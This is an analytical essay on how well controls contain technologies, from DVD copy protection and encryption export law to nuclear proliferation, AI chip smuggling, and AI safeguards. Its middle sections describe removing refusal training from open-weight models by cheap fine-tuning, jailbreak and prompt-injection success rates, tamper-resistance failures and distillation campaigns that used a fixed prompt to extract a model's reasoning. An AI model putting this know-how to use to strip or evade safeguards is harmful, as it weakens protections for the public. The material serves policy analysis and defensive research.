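Suppose a barrier would take one capable hobbyist 100 years to break, on average. A thousand such hobbyists would break it in about five weeks on average, and ten thousand in less than four days. A manufacturer that paid ten equally capable people to test the barrier for a year would have a 90 per cent chance of failing to break it.

The total effort still averages 100 years of work, however many people share it. If a million people then use the result, that is about 12 minutes of work per user.

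The formula overstates the danger if the searchers duplicate each other's work. Ten thousand people who all run the same few programs will find little more than one person would by running them all. The formula understates the danger if the searchers cooperate, because one can publish a partial solution and another can finish it.

Searchers also differ in skill, so Nλ becomes the sum of their individual rates, and a few experts may account for most of it. Three experts who would each need a year contribute 3 to the sum, while 10,000 amateurs who would each need 100,000 years contribute only 0.1. The defender would therefore gain far more by hiring the experts than by discouraging the amateurs.

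The assumption that searchers succeed or fail independently is most seriously wrong when nobody knows whether the barrier has a flaw. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it has none, no number of searchers can raise the chance of a break above 50 per cent, because without a flaw they all fail. This is why a sound 128-bit cipher can survive even if everyone in the world tries to break it.

### DeCSS

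Film studios encrypted DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS), introduced around 1996. Every licensed player had to contain keys for decrypting the discs, so anyone who bought a player also received the keys. In 1999 an anonymous programmer worked out the decryption method from a software player whose maker, Xing, had barely hidden its keys. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, added a graphical interface and published the result in October as a program called DeCSS, which let people who couldn't write code copy DVDs.

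The program's source code leaked before the end of the month. Once experts could study the cipher, they found that a good home computer could break it by brute force within a day. Programmers wrote hundreds of equivalent programs. In 2001 a US appeals court upheld a ban on distributing DeCSS, but Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen, and protesters printed the code on T-shirts.

Biddle and colleagues write that systems like CSS are vulnerable to "break once, break everywhere" attacks, because what an attacker learns from one player works on all the others. They expected every copy-protection system to leak, because some users of any widely distributed work will have it in a form they can copy, people will copy what interests them, and fast connections link them to each other. The technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2002) concluded from this that copy protection has to be perfect wherever people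 share files, because one unprotected copy can supply everyone.

Biddle and colleagues were writing about works sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers, and they explicitly excluded military and industrial secrets. Their argument therefore applies to an AI model whose weights anyone can download, but it doesn't show that weights held by one company will leak.

They also thought that the damage depends on how fast copies travel. If people can copy only within small, isolated groups, even a weak system like CSS protects well. Lawsuits had already closed Napster, which relied on a central index of its users' music files. Its successor Gnutella had no central index, but a tiny fraction of users supplied most of the files, and copyright owners could identify and threaten those users. Enforcing a rule can therefore slow the spread of a break even if it can't prevent the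 break.

### Keys that the owner can replace

The industry's next system, AACS, protected high-definition discs starting in 2006. It used a 128-bit cipher and let the licensing body block a compromised player from playing new discs, though it could still play old ones.

A disc player has to hold the decryption keys in memory while it shows a film, and in early 2007 members of an internet forum read the keys from there without breaking the cipher. They built on one another's discoveries, and in February one of them published a "processing key" that worked for every disc released up to then. The licensing body sent legal demands to websites that displayed the key. The news site Digg complied, but its users reposted the key so many times that the site gave up deleting it. Within days, a web search found almost 700,000 pages containing the key.

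The licensing body also repeatedly revoked compromised players' keys, which forced their owners to update their software, and issued discs with new processing keys.

| Key version | First discs | First known break | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2006 | February 2007 | 10 months |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | none (5 days before release) |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
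| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | none |
| 9 | about 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | 6½ months |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | 6 months |

A commercial copying program broke versions 7 and 8. Its maker kept the methods secret, which made them harder to block. The 2009 dates are when the keys were published, so the program may have copied those discs earlier. Replacing keys sometimes delayed copying for months and sometimes not at all. A six-month delay could cover much of a new film's sales, but new keys did not protect discs already sold.

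### Competing with free copies

Film and music companies survived without unbreakable copy protection. Biddle and colleagues advised sellers to compete with pirates on convenience and low cost. More security could reduce sales, because a song that plays only on certain devices is worth less to the buyer than a pirated copy that plays anywhere. They also pointed out that DVDs had succeeded far beyond the industry's expectations, although CSS was already broken.

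Their advice was a prediction, but later evidence supports it. When the American broadcaster NBC removed its programmes from Apple's iTunes store in December 2007, economists at Carnegie Mellon University estimated that piracy of those programmes rose by about 11 per cent. Some people had evidently been paying because it was easy. The increase is limited evidence for the approach, however, because it doesn't show whether easy access would persuade people who were already pirating the programmes to pay.

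A studio can tolerate those people, as a postal service can tolerate forged stamps. The same approach protects much less against someone who wants help with a weapon, because no company can sell him a convenient legal substitute.

### Encryption software and export law

Governments have tried to contain information with rules as well as barriers. In the early 1990s, US law classed strong encryption software as a munition and made it a crime to export it without a licence. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Friends posted it on computer networks, and people outside the United States soon had copies. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before closing the case in 1996 without charging him. He and his publishers also printed the source code as a book, because the export rules didn't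 cover books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition back into a working program.

The rule affected companies much more, because they had products to sell and could lose their licences. American firms generally limited the software they sold abroad to 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French student using about 120 computers took eight days to break a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape browser. Foreign customers had good reason to buy elsewhere, and American companies lobbied against the controls. The government relaxed them in stages, and from January 2000 it allowed the export of most retail encryption products after a review. But a lot of software still supported the weak export ciphers, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many browsers and websites to use them.

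The export rule failed to keep PGP in the country, but few American criminals seem to have been encrypting their phone calls eleven years after PGP's release, judging by the 2002 wiretap figures that Shamir quoted. PGP was hard to use, and both parties to a conversation needed it. Even if a break is free to copy, somebody still has to package it so that ordinary people can use it, as Johansen did with DeCSS. The rule may also have delayed strong encryption in mass-market products by several years, which an intelligence agency could count as a success.

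### Hosted models and released weights

A jailbreak is usually text, so whoever finds one can post it online, and thousands of people can try it the same day. But if the model runs on the developer's computers, everyone's requests pass through the same safeguards, and the developer can change those safeguards for all users at once. DVD makers could not do this, because their copy protection was in discs and players that customers had at home. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies describes finding attacks on hosted models and working with the developers to fix them.

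A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw or change the copies people have already downloaded. It can release a safer version later, but people who prefer the old one can keep it, just as discs already sold stayed the same when AACS changed its keys. Supporters of open models value this permanence because scientists can build on published weights without worrying that the company will withdraw or alter them.

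Permanence matters more when the safeguards inside the weights are easy to remove, as they were in 2023. That year Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish fine-tuned the largest chat version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 on a single graphics processor for less than $200. The resulting model refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests and kept its general abilities. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues also removed much of the refusal training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo that year for under 20 cents, using ten examples and OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. OpenAI could respond by screening what customers submitted, but Meta had no way to stop people from fine-tuning copies of Llama 2 they had already downloaded.

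It probably cost so little because refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier work that compares the effect of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around the model's underlying capabilities, which further fine-tuning can quickly remove. One person can remove the wrapper and publish the altered model, so others don't have to spend even the $200.

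### Making safeguards harder to remove

Researchers have tried to make models *tamper-resistant*, so that their safeguards survive changes to the weights. Most methods add a final stage of training, for example to scramble the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo existing methods within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment to the weights. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly disabled one of the best methods.

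One research team tried keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data from the start. A program searched the training text for terms associated with biological threats. In the strictest version, it removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the total. In another version, a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training. The team trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch and tested them on biology questions that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than an unfiltered one and about as well on other subjects.

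The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) from the relevant scientific literature, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

That attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. If each rents for $4 an hour, the attack costs about $136, well within the $1,000 budget of the amateurs on RAND's scale. The experiment therefore shows that filtering makes an attacker do a good deal more work, but not that it would stop one who spent $10,000 on computing and better data. Larger models might also infer some of the missing facts, which an experiment on a model of this size can't test.

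Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered the questions well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding one of the older methods made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages used together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model which only repeats what a search engine finds may add little, because the user could have searched without it. The capability gain would be larger if the model could also explain the passage or correct the user's mistakes.

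Safeguards on hosted models have improved faster than those on open-weight models. Davies reports that his team now needs much longer to jailbreak some hosted models, but that there has been "much, much less progress" when attackers can change the weights. Open-weight models also tend to start with weaker safeguards. In prompt injection tests by the safety company Gray Swan, attackers compromised Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL within 15 attempts 94.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent for Google's hosted Gemini 4 Argon, iAfrica reports. The tests used unaltered models, so the gap comes from how the developers trained them, not from anyone removing safeguards.

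### Training one model on another's answers

A model's abilities can spread even if its weights never leave the developer's servers. In *distillation*, a developer sends a strong model many prompts and trains a weaker model on the answers, so that it learns to respond similarly. Companies routinely do this to make cheaper versions of their own models, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges, but Anthropic objects to competitors doing it without permission.

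In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*.

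Banning accounts did not end the practice. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of secretly using Claude. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these figures for four of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
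| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | June and July |

Alibaba's campaign used about 3,500 accounts, which averaged about 43,000 exchanges each, compared with fewer than 700 each in the February cases. Anthropic was able to link the accounts because they all sent the same fixed instruction to make Claude reveal its reasoning, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

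Distillation is slower and more expensive than copying a file. The copier needs millions of answers and its own computers for training, and gets only an approximation of the original model. If each exchange cost two cents, Alibaba's exchanges would have cost about $3 million. The developer of the stronger model can also interrupt the process at any point by closing the copier's accounts. But if the copier publishes the weights of its new model, as Moonshot has done with some of its models, everyone else can download it for free.

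A filter for harmful requests does little to stop developers from copying a model by training on its answers, because they mostly want ordinary skills such as coding and reasoning. Anthropic argues that the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since a developer can leave refusals out of the training data. But the developer can't collect answers that the original model never gives, so blocking dangerous topics should also limit what the new model learns about them.

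Anthropic can count the exchanges on its own service, but it has to infer who was behind the accounts and can't directly measure how much the answers improved anyone's model. It also competes with the companies it accuses and has consistently supported export restrictions on China, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) points out. Others accuse American developers of training their models on people's work without permission, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

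The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and claimed that distillation is the core of those companies' development strategy. At least one detail looks wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

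The agencies recommend that developers share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Altered answers would make the copied data less useful, but they would also harm any legitimate customer the developer wrongly suspected. The customer might never notice the alteration, whereas a refusal would be obvious.

Stronger safeguards on one model can also lead people trying to copy its abilities to target another model instead. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported that Zhipu first tried to extract the hacking abilities of Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, found its defences too difficult to get past, and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

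## Getting the technology elsewhere: export controls, smuggling and non-proliferation

Zhipu's reported switch from Fable to an older Anthropic model is an example of *displacement*, in which a blocked attacker moves to another target, method or supplier. A safeguard can still be useful when this happens, since Zhipu had to settle for a weaker model. A control on one supplier works only to the extent that the alternatives are worse, more expensive or available later.

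Suppose a government bans the sale of AI chips to a foreign company that could earn $10 million from one batch. The company's choices, using invented figures, look like this.

| Source of computing power | Value to the company | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from the manufacturer | $10 million | $6 million | $4 million |
| Rent the same chips in a third country | $10 million | $7 million | $3 million |
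| Buy smuggled chips | $10 million | $9 million | $1 million |
| Buy weaker domestic chips | $5 million | $4.5 million | $0.5 million |

The ban costs the company only $1 million, because it can rent. Enforcing the same ban more strictly would cost the company nothing more. If the government also stops the renting, the company loses another $2 million, and if it stops the smuggling as well, another $500,000. Delay has a similar effect, because chips that arrive two years late are worth much less to a company whose rivals already have them.

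### Centrifuges and milling machines

A. Q. Khan, the engineer who took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. His employer let him translate secret documents. When he left at the end of 1975, he also had a list of the companies that made the centrifuge parts.

The list mattered because Pakistan could not yet make many of the parts. Export rules covered complete centrifuges, but many components have other uses, and European firms could often sell them legally. When Britain stopped exports of the inverters that power centrifuges, Pakistan's agents went to Canada for parts to build their own. By the mid-1980s, about ten years after the theft, Pakistan could produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

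Khan then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network that included a trading company in Dubai and a workshop in Malaysia. In October 2003 officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

His customers found the technology hard to use. Libya spent tens of millions of dollars and received parts and weapon drawings, but never built a working enrichment plant. Iran bought its first designs in 1987 and needed nearly 20 years to start enriching uranium at Natanz. Anyone could use a copy of DeCSS within minutes, but a country with a centrifuge design still needed special materials, precise machining and engineers who could keep thousands of centrifuges running together.

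The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair involved finished equipment. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to agree on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union four large milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The export papers described the machines as a simpler model that did not need CoCom's approval.

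The machines went to a Soviet shipyard, and the allies learned of the sale only because an employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom in 1985. Two Toshiba Machine executives received suspended prison sentences, and the United States banned the company's products for three years. Norwegian police then found that firms in several other CoCom countries had been selling similar machines to the Soviet Union since the 1970s. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the Japanese machines arrived, so historians still disagree about how much difference the sale made.

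### AI chips in China

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The number of chips smuggled can only be estimated. The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's development. The paper uses two methods and gives its results as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a powerful chip from 2022.

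One method starts with known cases. Epoch AI added up the chips reported smuggled in indictments and news stories, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled the result up to account for undiscovered cases. The other method multiplies the number of black-market vendors in China by how much each one sells. Reporters can find these vendors because selling the chips is legal inside China.

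| Method | Median estimate through 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Known cases | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chinese vendors | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling is discovered. Suppose 200,000 of the chips in the known cases reached China. If investigators discover 80 per cent of smuggling, the true total would be 250,000, but if they discover 10 per cent, it would be 2 million. Epoch AI assumed about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

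Two cases also account for about nine-tenths of the known total. In one, journalists reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company, had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia could find at its sites. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of exports to China, according to the Associated Press. Without Megaspeed, the known total would fall from about 282,000 to 171,000.

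Other evidence also suggests smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, though the true number could be far higher or lower.

By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips would provide about a third of the computing power in China. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented chips and estimates a total equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, mostly domestic chips and rented capacity. Smuggled chips would make up a little under a quarter of that total.

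### Prosecuting the smugglers

Smugglers usually sell through a middleman in a country to which exports need no licence. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. According to the indictment, 27 servers were shipped to Kuala Lumpur, and an alleged accomplice later told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China (Los Angeles Times, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026).

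The largest case involves about $2.5 billion of servers from a manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a company co-founder, a sales manager and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the indictment, Sun helped set up "dummy" servers in December 2025 for a US inspector who had come to check on machines that were already in China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun has pleaded guilty and that the company is not a defendant. The co-founder pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

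A month before that inspection, prosecutors had charged four people with exporting hundreds of Nvidia chips through a front company called Janford Realtor. Maruccia concluded in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that the smuggling had effectively ended. But Taiwan indicted nine more people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

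The profits help to explain why prosecutions haven't stopped the trade. In one deal that Epoch AI lists, servers that cost $180 million from the manufacturer sold for $230 million. Suppose a smuggler keeps $10 million of the difference and has a 25 per cent chance of going to prison. Prison would deter him only if he would pay more than $40 million to avoid it. Lui could face about 20 years if convicted, but *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that another smuggler was sentenced to a year and a day.

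### The export rules now

US policy has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Smugglers then moved over $1 billion of AI chips into China in about three months, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Epoch AI. The government lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that, on the same day, the Justice Department revealed it had broken up a smuggling ring.

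Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could usually rent them abroad without breaking US law. As WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, the Commerce Department had advised that providing computing power was not an export, because nothing went to the customer. Restricted companies had been renting from data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

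Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences, with exceptions, for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule formally cancels the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on exporting model weights. The government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

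The new rule depends on data centres knowing who ultimately owns their customers. Exporters must keep records of the data centre's checks and treat missing information as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work, so a company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected centres. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could use the chips to run models it already had. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

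So far the controls have made advanced chips much more expensive in China but have not cut off the supply. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and Nvidia says it won't support or repair them. Chinese chips are not yet a full replacement. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. This shortage makes the controls costly for Chinese companies and keeps smuggling profitable.

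### Why so few countries have nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed it. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

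Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, so the gap between 25 and nine doesn't measure what controls have achieved. But around thirty countries have at least considered building a bomb, and most of them stopped.

One explanation is that the material for a bomb is scarce. Between 1964 and 1967, an American weapons laboratory had a few young physicists design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets, and experts judged the result credible. But a bomb also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes an industrial plant. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp argues that this barrier is lower than it looks, because small teams in several countries developed centrifuges with little or no foreign help. Japan has tens of tonnes of separated plutonium but no bomb, so scarcity can't explain its restraint.

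The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, commits almost every country without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept inspections. A government that breaks it risks exposure and sanctions. It's hard to tell how much the treaty achieves, because countries that don't want a bomb have little reason to refuse to sign. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all joined and then worked on weapons.

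American allies had less need for a bomb of their own and a great deal to lose by building one. The United States promised to defend South Korea, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea to give up its weapons programme and cancel plans for a French plant that could have produced plutonium. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of sanctions usually deters countries that depend on the United States from starting a weapons programme. Sanctions look ineffective, he argues, because the countries that start one anyway and are sanctioned are those that depend on the United States least.

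Many governments may also not want nuclear weapons. Sweden had the industry to build them and a serious programme, which it abandoned in the 1960s. Jacques Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), argues that few leaders have ever wanted nuclear weapons strongly enough to decide to build them.

These explanations work better together than any does alone. Most countries that could have built a bomb quickly didn't want one enough to do so. Most that badly wanted one needed decades, which gave their governments time to change their minds, as Libya's did. The delay did not stop Pakistan or North Korea, which kept going for many years despite sanctions.

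### Whether blocked attackers move on

There have been too few nuclear programmes to show how often blocked attackers turn to something else, but criminologists have far more cases to study. In 2009, Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as locks, street lighting and cameras. The evaluations contained 574 checks for side effects, and 26 per cent found that crime had moved, for example to a neighbouring street or a different type of crime. In 27 per cent, crime also fell where nobody had taken any measures, perhaps because offenders did not know where the measures ended.

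The 26 per cent is the share of checks with results "consistent with" displacement, not the share of criminals who moved. Two reviewers made these judgements, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, which recommends using the numbers only as a general guide. Evaluators can also miss burglars who move to places the evaluators didn't check. But in the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, displacement to other places was usually smaller than the original reduction in crime. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reached a similar conclusion about policing concentrated in small areas.

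A change to Britain's gas supply gives some evidence about people in a desperate state of mind. Domestic gas made from coal contained poisonous carbon monoxide, and suppliers gradually replaced it with safer gas in the 1960s and 1970s. In *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988), Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew compared the annual suicide figures for England and Wales.

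| Suicides in England and Wales | 1963 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic gas | 2,368 | 23 |
| All other methods | 3,346 | 3,670 |
| Total | 5,714 | 3,693 |

Suicides by other methods rose by only about a seventh as much as deaths from gas fell. This was not a controlled experiment, and better medical care may have saved some people. But suicide was rising in most other European countries at the time, and the fall in Britain was almost entirely in deaths from gas. A temporary obstacle can save a life because many suicidal crises pass.

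Studies of car theft show that how far a safeguard shifts crime to other targets depends on how many targets it covers. Britain required steering locks only on new cars, starting in 1971. *Crime as Opportunity* (Mayhew et al., 1976) found that the new-car share of vehicles taken in London fell from 20.9 per cent in 1969 to 5.1 per cent in 1973, but thieves took older cars instead and the total did not fall. West Germany had required the locks on all cars, old and new, and thefts there fell substantially.

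From 1998, the European Union required new cars to have electronic immobilisers, which stop the engine from starting without the right key. In *The Engine Immobiliser* (2016), Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard compared Dutch thefts of the same car models built in different years. They estimated that the rule cut car theft by about half between 1995 and 2008, after allowing for thieves who switched to older cars. The rule cost about €1,500 per theft prevented.

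In the United States, where immobilisers were optional, they were standard on 96 per cent of other makers' 2015 models and 26 per cent of Hyundai and Kia models. Videos later showed people how to steal the unprotected cars. Insurance claims for stolen Hyundais and Kias rose more than tenfold between early 2020 and early 2023, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute.

### Opportunists and determined attackers

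Most of this evidence is about people who act on impulse or can easily do without the prize. Like the burglar, a person who is blocked will try another option if it still seems worth the money, effort and risk. A few minutes of extra work can deter a teenager who wants to drive a stolen car for an evening, but a government that wants a nuclear weapon will consider options that cost billions. Averages across all offenders are therefore a poor guide to how the most determined few will behave.

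Car thieves differ in the same way. In a 2004 study of England and Wales, Rick Brown found that immobilisers reduced temporary theft, such as joyriding, more than permanent theft, which is more often the work of professionals. Professionals later learned to copy or relay the signals of electronic keys.

Evidence suggests that terrorists switch to other kinds of attack when one becomes harder. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, 1993) examined quarterly counts of attacks between 1968 and 1988. After airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Assassinations of officials elsewhere increased after American embassies became better protected. The data can't show whether the same people switched, but the groups as a whole plainly hadn't given up.

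A control on AI models is therefore likely to deter many casual users permanently and lead most determined attackers to look for another model.

### How long a restriction on an AI model lasts

An open-weight model is often the easiest substitute for a restricted AI model. Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose weights are private, by how many months earlier the closed models achieved the same results.

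Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general index of capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for cyber capabilities, based on Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates that result to October 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar range in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and using software flaws. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.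 Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. The network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show how either model would do against a well-protected company.

Some researchers think such figures make open-weight models look too good. *How far behind are open models* argues, based on tests whose questions developers have not seen, that the lag is almost twice what public tests suggest. The lag can also grow when closed models improve suddenly. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes cyber tests of another open-weight model, Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2 per cent, while top US models averaged 76.2 per cent.

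But GLM-5.3 arrived a month later and did much better in Anthropic's tests. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model produced working attacks on browser software in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which was only four months older. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM's developer, and was arguing that the release was dangerous, so its results may be biased. But a competitor also has little reason to exaggerate how close a rival has come.

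If the lag is six months, restricting a new model's hacking abilities works for about six months against anyone who can run an open-weight model. After that, the restricted model would add little to what such an attacker can already do. The attacker also needs little money. AISI estimated that a long run against its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the comparable closed models. A restriction on a single company's model, such as the 2026 US export order on Claude Fable 5, may lose its effect sooner, because attackers can switch to other companies' hosted models, which have different safeguards.

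A six-month lead can still be valuable if defenders use the time. A software company with early access to the restricted model can look for flaws in its own software and fix them before attackers have a comparable tool. If developers restrict each new model, attackers may stay about six months behind for years, which helps as long as defenders keep fixing the flaws they find with the newest model.

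Staying ahead helps much less when the danger begins at a fixed level of capability. If a model can give someone the missing knowledge for a biological weapon, that danger remains even if a better model exists elsewhere. A six-month restriction delays the danger by six months, but developing and stockpiling a vaccine may take years. AISI measured only cyber capabilities and warns against applying its figures to other fields, so the lag in biology could be quite different.

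### What makes a control last

Several conditions favoured the controls that lasted longest. The table compares these controls with some that leaked. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the lithography machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips.

| Controlled technology | Scarce physical input | Suppliers | Are violations visible? | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
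| Nuclear weapons | yes | few | often | weak in most countries | nine nuclear states |
| Most advanced lithography machines, to China | yes | one | yes | strong | no licensed sales |
| AI chips, to China | yes | few makers, many resellers | seldom | strong | heavy smuggling |
| Milling machines, to the Soviet Union | yes | several | seldom | strong | repeated sales |
| Encryption software | no | many | seldom | moderate at first | copies abroad at once |
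| Open-weight AI models | no, once released | anyone with a copy | seldom | strong | no control after release |

A scarce physical input helps controls work because each new user needs more of it. Khan could copy a design at no cost, but his customers still had to obtain every centrifuge. Controls are also easier to enforce when there are few suppliers, because each one is another place to buy. The Dutch government can keep ASML's machines out of China by refusing one company a licence, whereas CoCom needed every member to watch all its machine-tool makers.

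Violations are easier to detect when the controlled item is large. ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines are about as big as a bus and need the company's engineers to keep them running, so ASML would soon notice if one turned up in the wrong country. But an H100 chip fits in a suitcase, and a reseller can legally ship a server to Malaysia before anyone diverts it. Nuclear inspectors can visit declared sites and take samples, but even they missed most of Iraq's weapons programme before 1991.

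The same comparison suggests which parts of AI development governments could control for longest. Training a leading model takes a very large number of chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Chip factories and their equipment are even scarcer. The finished model's weights are much harder to control because they are only a file.

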